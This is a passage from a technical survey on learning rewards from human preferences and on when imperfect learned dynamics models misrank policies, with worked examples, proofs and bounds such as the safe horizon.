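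One experiment tested whether this helps to choose between whole models. To make that judgement feasible, the two models differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared the answers to each prompt, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO that used the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, the version with amounts was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.)

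In a second experiment, an existing reward model took the place of the human. Training on its reward differences, which contained no error, gave a 50% higher average reward than training on its choices alone.

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the human data, both with the stated amounts and with ordinary DPO, which doesn't use them. The two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without. Weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 5.9% with amounts and 3.8% without. Both rates are low, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for them.

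The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $50 to a labeller is exactly ten times as good as one worth $5. This is least plausible for the most serious errors, because there is a limit to what anyone can pay to avoid them. The amounts were also hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and actual payments are not very different. Overstating every amount by the same factor does no harm, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, but overstating some kinds of improvement more than others changes the trade-offs.

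Only five people labelled the data, and their agreement on a small shared set of examples was about 67%. Some judged improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and the dataset combines both kinds of judgement. To make labellers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but this would also remove any real difference in how much people care.

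They also argue that the distribution of the stated amounts contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because it is more peaked than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the logistic curve in Sun and colleagues' derivation describes errors in judging a given pair and doesn't restrict how the true differences vary from pair to pair.

A cheaper option is to ask raters whether one answer is slightly, moderately or significantly better than the other. These labels can distinguish a small improvement from a large one even when everyone notices both. Developers have often turned such labels into numbers by hand. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn from the data how large a reward difference each label represents. Their method predicted the label to within one level about 85%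 of the time. It still assumes that "significantly better" covers the same range of reward differences for every prompt.

Distances may not be needed for every comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that, for m strategies, needs a number of numerical judgements proportional only to (log m)² and keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor regardless of m.

### Pooling people who disagree

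Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer's preferences. Comparisons usually come from many people, and pooling them can produce a ranking that no reward expresses. Suppose three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses the same frequencies to show how the Bradley–Terry model fails. Matching each frequency of 2/3 requires a reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

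*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some reward matches every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. It also shows that if at least three people rank the answers at random, in a fairly general sense, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But real people's rankings agree more than random ones do, and one cycle among poor answers may do little damage.

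One alternative is to do without a reward and choose a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise votes. In the example, this lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

Pooling also causes trouble when there are no cycles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each answer can receive any reward, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and answers with higher rewards have higher predicted rates.

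The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on what else is in the data. Suppose three people out of five prefer A to B, so A has the higher reward. Now add C, a slightly worse copy of B. The same three people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two B, C, A. A beats each alternative 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B now has the higher reward. This is a practical concern because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

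Pooled frequencies also don't show how strongly people feel, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If A is better than B by 0.85 for everyone, A wins 70% of the time. If A is better by 10 for 40% of people and the rest are indifferent, A also wins 70% of the time, but the average difference is 4 rather than 0.85.

A reward function usually scores answers by certain features, so the choice of features affects which disagreements it has to reconcile. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the error in predicting pooled choices into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to distinguish answers that people rank differently, and richer features reduce it. The other comes from cycles in the pooled choices, which richer features can expose. In tests that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest with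 an intermediate number of features.

### Reversing a unanimous choice

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a learned reward should rank the preferred answer higher. The Bradley–Terry model guarantees this when each answer can receive any reward, because the preferred answer wins at least as often as the other against every third answer. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, can get this ranking wrong when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features.

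Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that has one annotator, three answers and two features. The table adds numbers to their example. The annotator scores each answer as half its first feature plus its second. The fitted reward minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, subject to the squares of its two weights adding up to 1.

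| Answer | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| R | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The fitted reward ranks Q and R in the wrong order. The annotator's own weights, rescaled to meet the requirement, would rank all three answers correctly, but their loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights. P differs from the other two answers mainly in the first feature, where the difference is large, so widening P's lead reduces the loss more than putting Q and R in the right order.

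The limit on the weights has to be imposed when there is a single annotator, but when several annotators disagree, the loss itself creates one. A wide margin in a disputed direction incurs a large loss on the comparisons made by annotators with the opposite preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters. They also prove that, under further assumptions, unanimity holds for weighted sums when the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. Even then, the reward function can reverse majority preferences.

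Sometimes no weighted sum of features gives the right ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers whose only feature equals 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A weighted sum can produce only two of the six strict rankings, as with policies whose visit counts lie on a line. Adding a separate correction to each answer's reward makes every ranking possible, but a new answer has no correction. Nasipuri et al. therefore choose weights that keep both the corrections and the number of misordered pairs small. On a real dataset, their weighted sum violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry model.

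## Learned dynamics models as proxies

A learned model of a maze may contain a gap where the real maze has a wall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a route that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the real route takes seven. The model ranks the shorter route first, but an agent that tries it in the real maze gets stuck at the wall.

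*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this failure into a definition. Keep the reward fixed, and let T and T′ be two dynamics models, such as the true one and a learned one. They are exploitable on a policy set if it contains policies π and π′ such that J(π) > J(π′) under T and J(π′) > J(π) under T′. The main theorem matches the one for rewards:

If a policy set contains an open set, then any two dynamics models that are non-trivial and not equivalent on it are exploitable.

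The conditions on the decision process are the same as for rewards, and the theorem again covers the nearly optimal policies and the nearly deterministic ones.

The trap model, in which the agent can never leave state 1, is an example. It ties some of the four deterministic policies of the two-state process but reverses no pair of them. It can reverse a pair when randomised policies are allowed. One such policy takes action 1 in state 0 with probability p = 0.75 and action 0 in state 1 with probability q = 1. Its true value is 4.18, higher than the 3.5 of π₁₁. In the trap model its value is only 3.14, while π₁₁ still has 3.5, so the model ranks the worse policy higher.

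### Why the proofs for rewards do not carry over

Value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Suppose action 1 moves the agent out of state 0 with probability t and otherwise leaves it there. The value of π₁₁ is then 2 + 3/(1+t), which is 5 when t is 0 and 3.5 when t is 1. When t is 0.5, the value is 4, whereas it would be 4.25 if value were linear in t.

A designer can double a reward function or reverse its sign, but transition probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The possible dynamics of the two-state process fill a four-dimensional cube, and no point in it corresponds to −R, the reward that reverses every preference. The proof that finite policy sets have safe inexact rewards relies on a path from R to −R, so it does not apply directly to dynamics.

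The proof for open sets, which compares two level planes, fails for another reason. Every stationary policy in the two-state process has its own point in the kite, so we can also mark its value under the trap model there. Under any reward, policies of equal value lie on parallel lines. Under the trap model, they lie on lines that fan out from the point (0,−1), below the kite. One of these lines, where p is 1/4, is also a level line of the true value, and every policy on it has value 2 under both dynamics. Two non-trivial rewards that share one level line share all of them, but the trap model and the true dynamics share only this one.

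The proof that mixes the best policy with the worst carries over, because a mixture's value is the average of its parts' values under any dynamics. But a single policy has to reproduce the mixture under both dynamics. A policy with full memory can do this. The non-stationary policies in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* depend only on the current state and the time step, so they would generally need different action probabilities under the two dynamics. The argument also doesn't cover stationary policies, which need a new proof.

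### Comparing slopes

The new proof works directly with action probabilities. Its starting point is that the value of a stationary policy is always a ratio of two polynomials in them. In the two-state process, let V(0) and V(1) be the values of starting in each state. Each equals the immediate reward plus half the average value of the next state:

V(0) = 4p + 0.5·[(1−p)·V(0) + p·V(1)]
V(1) = 1 + 0.5·[q·V(0) + (1−q)·V(1)]

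Solving these equations and averaging over the two starting states gives

J = (1 + 6p + 8pq) / (1 + p + q).

The same calculation for the trap model gives (1 + 6p)/(1 + p). Adding states adds equations, but they are still linear in the unknown values, so the solution is still a ratio of polynomials. If such a ratio is zero on an open set, however small, it is zero everywhere.

The gradient of J at a policy is the vector of rates at which the value changes with each action probability. At the policy that tosses a coin at every step (p = q = 0.5), the true value rises at a rate of 3.5 as p increases and 0.5 as q increases. In the trap model, the rates are 2.22 and 0. The two gradients point in different directions, so some small change in the policy must raise one value and lower the other. For example, lowering p to 0.49 and raising q to 0.6 increases the true value from 3 to 3.011 but decreases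 the trap value from 2.667 to 2.644.

This works at any policy in an open set where the gradients are not parallel or point in opposite directions. Avoiding a reversal therefore requires the two gradients to point the same way at every policy in the set where both are nonzero. The rest of the proof shows that the two dynamics must then rank all stationary policies identically.

1. The gradients are parallel when certain products of their entries are equal. With two action probabilities, the condition is that the p-slope of J₁ times the q-slope of J₂ equals the q-slope of J₁ times the p-slope of J₂. The difference between these products is a ratio of polynomials. It is zero on the open set, so it is zero everywhere, and the gradients are parallel at every policy.
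2. A non-trivial value has no flat spots among the policies that take every action with positive probability, because it is linear in the visit counts and small changes in the counts correspond to small changes in the policy. One gradient is therefore always a non-zero multiple of the other. The multiple changes continuously and is positive on the open set, so it is positive everywhere.
3. Take two policies with the same J₁. In the space of visit counts, the policies with that value form a flat slice through a convex region, so we can walk from one policy to the other without leaving the slice. J₁ stays constant along the way. Since the gradients are parallel, J₂ also stays constant, and the two policies tie under both dynamics.
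4. A step that raises J₁ from one slice to the next also raises J₂, because the gradients point the same way. J₂ is therefore a strictly increasing function of J₁. Continuity extends this to policies that never take some actions.

The visit counts in these steps may come from different dynamics for J₁ and J₂, since each step uses only one set of counts at a time. The argument also holds when J₁ and J₂ have different rewards. If they differ only in the reward, the theorem about hackable rewards follows as a special case. The argument also covers a proxy with both the wrong dynamics and the wrong reward.

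The theorem allows for wrong dynamics that still rank every policy correctly, but the two-state process with the true reward has none. If two dynamics gave the same ranking, they would have the same curves of equal value, and comparing the coefficients of those curves shows that all four transition probabilities must match. No dynamics are trivial for this reward, so any error in a transition probability, however small, reverses the order of some pair of stationary policies.

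### Finite policy sets

The trap model shows that inexact dynamics can be safe on a finite policy set. For rewards, a safe inexact proxy exists whenever the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by an example that this condition does not guarantee a safe inexact proxy for dynamics.

This example has the same two states, two actions and equal starting probabilities, but the reward is 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1, and 0 otherwise. The policy set contains π₀₁, π₀₀ and π₁₀.

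- π₀₁ takes the rewarded action in both states. With a discount factor of 0.5, its value is 2 whatever the transition probabilities are.
- π₁₀ never takes a rewarded action, so its value is always 0.
- π₀₀ earns 1 whenever it is in state 0. The process starts in each state half the time, so the discounted count of each state is at least 0.5, and the value of π₀₀ is between 0.5 and 1.5.

Every dynamics model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no inexact partner exists, safe or unsafe. With rewards, an inexact but safe partner is easy to find. For example, in the original environment, also giving a reward of 1 for action 0 in state 1 ties π₀₀ with π₀₁ and leaves both above π₁₀.

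The paper presents this as bad news because it rules out a general guarantee, but it also means that anyone choosing among these three policies will choose correctly even with a wildly inaccurate model.

Part of the argument for rewards also works for dynamics. Suppose some dynamics T′ reverse a strict preference under T. Averages of T and T′ are also possible dynamics, so we can change T gradually into T′ and stop at the first new tie, as in the proof for rewards. Unless all the policies tie at once, the dynamics at that point are inexact, safe and non-trivial. The argument doesn't apply to the three-policy example, because no T′ reverses a preference there. With only two policies, it fails even when some T′ reverses the preference, because the first new tie includes both policies.

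Nobody has yet found a condition on the task and the policy set that is both necessary and sufficient for a safe inexact model to exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists this as an open question and says a simple answer is unlikely, because value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way. It suggests starting with special cases, such as deterministic policies in processes with extra structure.

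### From exploitable dynamics to hackable rewards

Any reversal caused by wrong dynamics can also be caused by a wrong reward. Suppose the true dynamics rank π above π′ and the learned dynamics rank π′ above π. Keep the true dynamics and define a new reward as the difference in true visit counts,

R′(s,a) = F(s,a) under π′ − F(s,a) under π.

Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds the value of π by the sum of these squared differences, which is positive. R′ therefore ranks π′ above π, while the true reward ranks π higher, so the two rewards are hackable.

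In the reversal from the start of this section, π is the policy with p = 0.75 and q = 1, and π′ is π₁₁. Subtracting π's visit counts from those of π₁₁ gives rewards of about −0.27, −0.32, −0.91 and 1.5 for the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Under this reward, π₁₁ is better than π by 3.25.

The construction uses only the fact that the learned transition probabilities reverse the order of this pair, not the probabilities themselves, and it would work for any two policies with different true values. R′ reproduces this one reversal, not the learned model's whole ranking. No reward could reproduce the trap model's whole ranking, because that model's level lines fan out, while a reward's level lines are parallel.

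The converse fails. Suppose one reward gives 1 for action 0 in every state and another gives 1 for action 1 in every state. These rewards are hackable on the policy set {π₀₀, π₁₁}. But under either reward, changing the dynamics doesn't affect the value of either policy, because each policy receives the same reward at every step in every state. This depends on each policy taking the same action in every state. Under the first reward, π₀₁ receives 1 only in state 0, so its value depends on the dynamics.

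### Wrong dynamics that rank correctly

In some cases the dynamics cannot affect the ranking. If the discount factor is 0, only the first reward counts, and it arrives before any transition. If neither the reward nor any of the policies depends on the state, each policy's average reward is the same at every step, whichever states the agent visits.

Even when the dynamics do matter, a wrong model can rank all stationary policies correctly. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 for each day it starts in working order, and its operator can be careful or careless each day. Carelessness always breaks the machine for good, but in the learned model the chance is only one half. With a discount factor of 0.5, an operator who is careless with probability p each day has a true value of 2/(1+p) and a model value of 2/(1+0.5p). Both fall as p rises, so the ranking is the same.

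The model still misranks some mixtures of policies. An operator who is careless half the time has a true value of 1.33 and a model value of 1.6. Another operator decides on the first day either to be careful forever, with probability 3/8, or to be careless until the machine breaks. This mixture has a higher true value, 1.375, but a lower model value, 1.58. This could not happen with a reward proxy that ranks all stationary policies correctly, because its values are a positive affine transformation of the true ones. When a dynamics model ranks those policies correctly, its values are only guaranteed to be a strictly increasing function of the true ones, which may not preserve the ranking of mixtures.

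The three-state example in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes another case of agreement, in which the discount factor is 0.9 and the learned model blends 70% of the true transition probabilities with 30% of a uniform distribution over states. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) prove in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that mixing a share ε of uniform transitions into the dynamics gives the same optimal policy as keeping the true dynamics and lowering the discount factor from γ to (1−ε)γ. After a uniform transition, the agent's new state doesn't depend on its last action, so later consequences count for less.

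If the process starts in each state with equal probability, as it does in this example, then by the same algebra every policy's value in the blended model is a fixed multiple of its value under the true dynamics at the lower discount factor. The two values therefore rank all policies identically, and using the blend here amounts to lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.63.

A lower discount factor can change the ranking. The ranking stays the same in the paper's example because the policies differ only in θ, the probability of taking a certain action, and both values rise with θ. These policies form a curve, which contains no open set. On the set of all stationary policies, the gradients are not parallel, and the two models are exploitable.

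The two-state process behaves the same way. The last column of the table uses the average of the true transition probabilities and uniform ones, which acts like a discount factor of 0.25.

| Policy | p | q | True value | Trap model | Half-uniform blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| π₀₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| π₁₀ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 |
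| tosses a coin at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| a small change to the coin-tosser | 0.49 | 0.6 | 3.01 | 2.64 | 2.99 |
| usually takes action 1 in state 0, always action 0 in state 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 4.18 | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The blend ranks the four deterministic policies correctly, but it misranks the coin-tossing policy and its neighbour. It also ranks π₁₁ above the policy in the last row, although π₁₁ is actually worse by 0.68.

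### Equal values and equal rankings

An older approach asks the model to get certain numbers right instead of a ranking. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a model with limited capacity cannot predict everything, and argue that it should predict what planning uses. Many planning methods repeat one operation, the Bellman update. It takes a function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns for each state s

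E[ r + γ·v(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the average is over the policy's actions and the transitions. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

The guarantee from value equivalence depends heavily on which functions are in the set. If the set contains only constant functions, every dynamics model with the right reward is value equivalent to the true model, because a constant function assigns the same value to every next state. If the set contains all functions, and the policies together take every action in every state, only the true model qualifies. In the two-state process, one non-constant function and two policies such as π₀₀ and π₁₁ are enough to identify the true model, because each transition involves only one unknown probability.

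In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues remove the need to choose functions by requiring each chosen policy to have the same value from every starting state under the model as in reality. Equivalently, the model must give the correct Bellman update when applied to each policy's true value function. Many models can meet this condition even for the set of all policies. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects any policy's value, the model may predict anything for it.

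Proper value equivalence implies agreement in ranking, since equal values give equal orders, but a model can rank policies correctly without it. The machine model ranks every stationary policy correctly but gets nearly all of their values wrong, and the half-uniform blend ranks the four deterministic policies correctly but gets two of their values wrong. The trap model has proper value equivalence for π₀₁ and π₁₁, which never leave state 1, but not for the other two deterministic policies.

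Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model assigns every deterministic policy its true value from every state, then a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. This guarantee can fail if the requirement omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might assign it too low a value.

A learned dynamics model can give the correct value for every deterministic policy and still give wrong values for randomised ones. The paper gives an example with three states in which the model is wrong about one action in the middle state. The error affects a policy's value only when the policy can go back and forth between the first and third states, which no deterministic policy can do. A reward proxy that gives the correct value for every deterministic policy also does so for every stationary randomised policy, because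 such a policy has the same visit counts as some mixture of deterministic policies, so its value is the same mixture of their values.

A practical advantage of value equivalence is that a program can be trained towards it. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A change to MuZero based on this idea gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) concludes that anyone who calls a model faithful should state for which policies, value functions and outcomes. A claim of safety from reversals should also specify the policy set, because that safety depends on it.

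### Training and testing models for ranking

Dynamics models are usually trained to minimise their error in predicting the next state. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that if the best-fitting model is still imperfect, it ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward. For example, suppose the model underestimates the chance that an action leads to a certain region. If reaching the region earns a reward of 1, and an alternative pays a sure amount between the estimated chance and the true one, the model ranks the alternative higher even though the action has the higher expected reward. The theorem lets us choose the reward after seeing the model's error, whereas exploitability holds the reward fixed.

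The paper's example is a diabetes patient with three possible treatment plans, which use high, low and adaptive doses of insulin. The adaptive plan is best because it keeps glucose in the healthy range for longest. One model predicts glucose levels with a smaller average error but ranks the adaptive plan last. Another has a larger average error but ranks the plans correctly because it puts the levels in the right ranges.

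Amad and van der Schaar therefore add a term to the training objective that penalises misordered pairs of policies. They don't know the true order, so they estimate each policy's value from recorded data. In simulated control tasks, this more than halved the value lost by choosing the wrong policy, while the squared prediction error rose by 17%. The improvement extended to policies not used in training. But errors in the estimated order can carry over to the model, and ranking a finite list of policies correctly doesn't guarantee that nearby policies will be ranked correctly.

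Large prediction errors can be harmless to a ranking of policies if the policies share them. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, point out that when a model estimates the gap between two policies' values, its error is the difference between its errors on the two policies. A model that underrates every policy by the same amount therefore ranks them perfectly. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, and ranked them with a learned model. Kendall's correlation with the true ranking was 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker. For the walker, the model misordered 4.4% of policy pairs from the same training run but 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. The cheetah did not show this pattern, so similar training is not a reliable sign that errors will cancel.

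They then continued training ten policies for each robot inside the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 for the cheetah, whose original policies ranged from 40 to 116, and by 29 for the walker, whose original policies ranged from 24 to 171. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so the model generally did not rank the damaged policies above the originals. Training inside a model can therefore make policies worse in ways that the definition of exploitability does not capture.

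Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect reversals mainly in situations that the training data barely covers. They propose repairing the model there by showing people two imagined sequences of events and asking which is more realistic, not which is better, because a judge might prefer a short route through a wall. In mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, against 93.2% when the comparisons did not target uncertain places. A program made the judgments instead of people, and the experiment measured prediction errors, not reversals between policies.

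## How large a reversal an imperfect dynamics model allows

A learned dynamics model almost always reverses the ranking of some pair of policies when the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, but the resulting loss in return may be very small. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε to its definition. Two dynamics models are *ε-exploitable* on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π is better by more than ε under one model and π′ is better by more than ε under the other. Ordinary exploitability is the case ε = 0.

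In the two-state process, the trap model's largest reversal among stationary policies is between π₁₁ and a policy that leaves state 0 with probability 0.69 and always leaves state 1. Their true values are 3.5 and 3.96, but in the trap model they are 3.5 and 3.04. Both gaps are about 0.46, so the trap model is ε-exploitable on stationary policies only when ε is below about 0.46.

### From transition errors to value errors

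Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of next states, after any state and action. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon, which is the total weight of all the time steps and therefore the highest possible value.

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's values under two models can differ. If the models have the same rewards, a common version is

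|J(π) − J′(π)| ≤ h(h−1)δ.

Each step adds at most δ to the share of probability that is misplaced, so after t steps that share is at most tδ. Each unit of misplaced probability lowers the expected reward at a step by at most 1, so the total discounted loss is at most the sum of γᵗ·tδ over all steps, which is h(h−1)δ.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, object that this reasoning soon misplaces more than all of the probability. When δ is 0.01, for instance, tδ reaches 2 after 200 steps. They track the overlap between the two models' predictions instead. For each state, take the smaller of the two probabilities of being there at step t, and add these up. The overlap starts at 1. Wherever the models agree on the current state, they also agree on at least a share 1−δ of what follows, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Only the rest can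 cause a difference in reward, which gives

|J(π) − J′(π)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ[1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

B denotes the right-hand side. If h is 100 and δ is 0.05, B is 83. The older bound is 495 in the same case, although no value can exceed 100.

### The safe horizon

Suppose that π is better than π′ by more than ε under J, and worse by more than ε under J′. Adding the two gaps and rearranging gives

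[J(π) − J′(π)] + [J′(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket is the difference between one policy's values under the two models, so it is at most B. Such a reversal therefore requires B to be greater than ε. B grows with the horizon, and solving B = ε for h gives the longest horizon at which the models cannot be ε-exploitable:

H = [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this the safe horizon, and it applies to every policy set. If δ is 0.01 and the tolerance ε is 1, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909. The paper also gives a simpler rule that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which here means any horizon below 10 steps.

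When the tolerance is 1, the exact formula for the safe horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 requires δ to be about 0.0001. If the models can disagree completely (δ = 1), the safe horizon is only 1 + ε.

If the task instead ends after a fixed number of steps and all steps count equally, Lobel and Parr's version of the bound allows 14 steps with the same δ and tolerance. They also account for errors in the rewards. If the model's rewards are wrong by up to 0.05, the bound on value errors at a horizon of 11 rises from 1 to 1.5.

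No formula based only on δ, ε and the discount factor can guarantee a longer horizon. For example, suppose an agent starts in state 0, earns 1 for every step it spends there, and earns nothing after moving to state 1, which it can never leave. Under the first model, action 0 always stays in state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1 with probability δ. Under the second model, the two actions swap effects. If δ is 0.01 and the horizon is 11, always taking action 0 is worth 11 under the first model and 10 under the second. These values are reversed for always taking action 1. The two policies differ by exactly 1 under each model, and any longer horizon makes the difference larger.

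However, the reversals in a given process can be much smaller than the bound. The table shows the paper's results for its three-state example, where the discount factor is 0.9 and values lie between 0 and 10.

| Learned model | δ | Largest actual reversal | Exact bound | Bound from the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives both actions the same effects | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| blends the truth with uniform transitions | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
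| first model from a random search | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| second model from a random search | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

The square-root rule gives no information here because all its bounds are above 10. The exact bounds are not much better, and they put the last two models in the wrong order, since the model with the larger δ has the smaller reversal. The bounds are loose partly because the example's policy set is narrow, and a larger set could contain larger reversals.

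The bound is also loose for the trap model. With a δ of 1, a horizon of 2 and a reward range of 4, the bound is 4, almost nine times the actual value of 0.46.

### A small ε does not mean a small loss

Because both gaps have to exceed ε, the definition excludes reversals in which the policies have nearly equal values under the learned model, however large the true difference is. In the earlier example, an agent earns 1 per step in state 0, with a horizon of 11. If action 0 always stays and action 1 always leaves in the true dynamics, the two constant policies are worth 11 and 1. In a learned model, action 0 has a 50% chance of leaving and action 1 a 49.9% chance. Both policies are worth about 2.0 under that model, but action 1 ranks slightly higher. The models are not ε-exploitable for any ε above 0.004, yet following the learned model's ranking lowers the true return by 10.

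*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies predictive models that stand in for expensive tests, such as laboratory experiments. Its criterion measures only the gap in true value between candidates. Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction comes within ε of the best available, for every set of candidates, if and only if the model never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If the model does reverse such a pair, the choice falls short by more than ε when those two are the only candidates. Conversely, if a choice falls short by more than ε, the model has reversed the chosen candidate and the best one.

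The simulation lemma can give this stronger guarantee over a shorter horizon. Lobel and Parr show that following the model's best policy loses at most 2B, because the model's value estimates for that policy and for the truly best policy can each be off by up to B. The same argument applies to any choice between two policies. Limiting the true loss to 1 therefore requires B to be at most 0.5, which reduces the safe horizon from 11 steps to 7.8 when δ is 0.01.

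### Why prediction error does not settle the ranking

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which the size of a model's prediction error is a poor guide to whether the model ranks actions correctly. In the first, an agent chooses between two actions and earns a reward if it reaches a good state. Action 0 succeeds 50% of the time. Action 1 succeeds 49% of the time, but the model predicts 51%. The model's only error is 2 percentage points, yet it ranks the actions in the wrong order. An error of any smaller size can also reverse the order if the actions are close enough in value.

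In the second example, the next state has two features, and only the first affects the reward. The model predicts the first feature perfectly and always gets the second wrong. None of the states it predicts ever occurs, so δ is 1, the largest possible error. Even so, every policy's value under the model equals its true value.

A model can also be reliable for one comparison and unreliable for another. If the first example included a third action whose true and predicted success rates were both 75%, the model's error could not affect the choice between that action and either of the others, but it would still reverse the order of the first two.

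Speeding up a model can also change how it ranks policies. Some video models build their predictions in several sampling steps, and fewer steps take less computing. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents (2026)* compares five such models on three robot policies. With two sampling steps, the models trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Two other models kept the real order of all three policies.

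### Errors that cancel

Errors that two policies share do not affect their ranking. If e(π) = J(π) − J′(π) is the learned model's error on policy π, then for any two policies π and μ,

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [J′(π) − J′(μ)] = e(π) − e(μ).

The simulation lemma misses this cancellation because it limits each error separately and allows for the case where they have opposite signs.

Ariq and Ahmad trace each error back to individual actions. Let V′(s′) be the policy's value from state s′ in the model. The one-step error for action a in state s is

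b(s,a) = R(s,a) − R′(s,a) + γ·[average V′(s′) under the true transitions − average V′(s′) under the model's].

The value error in a state is the one-step error plus γ times the average value error in the true next state. Applying this repeatedly along the policy's path collects every one-step error, weighted by how often the policy really makes it:

e(π) = Σ F(s,a)·b(s,a), summed over all pairs (s,a).

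The trap model, for example, is wrong only about action 0 in state 1. One policy, π, leaves state 0 with probability 0.75 and always leaves state 1. Each time π takes the misjudged action, the result is worth 1.14 more than the trap model predicts. The discounted number of times it does so is 0.91, so its error e(π) is 1.04. The policy π₁₁ never takes that action, so its error is 0. The true gap between the two policies is 0.68, and subtracting 1.04 gives a predicted gap of −0.36, so the model reverses their ranking.

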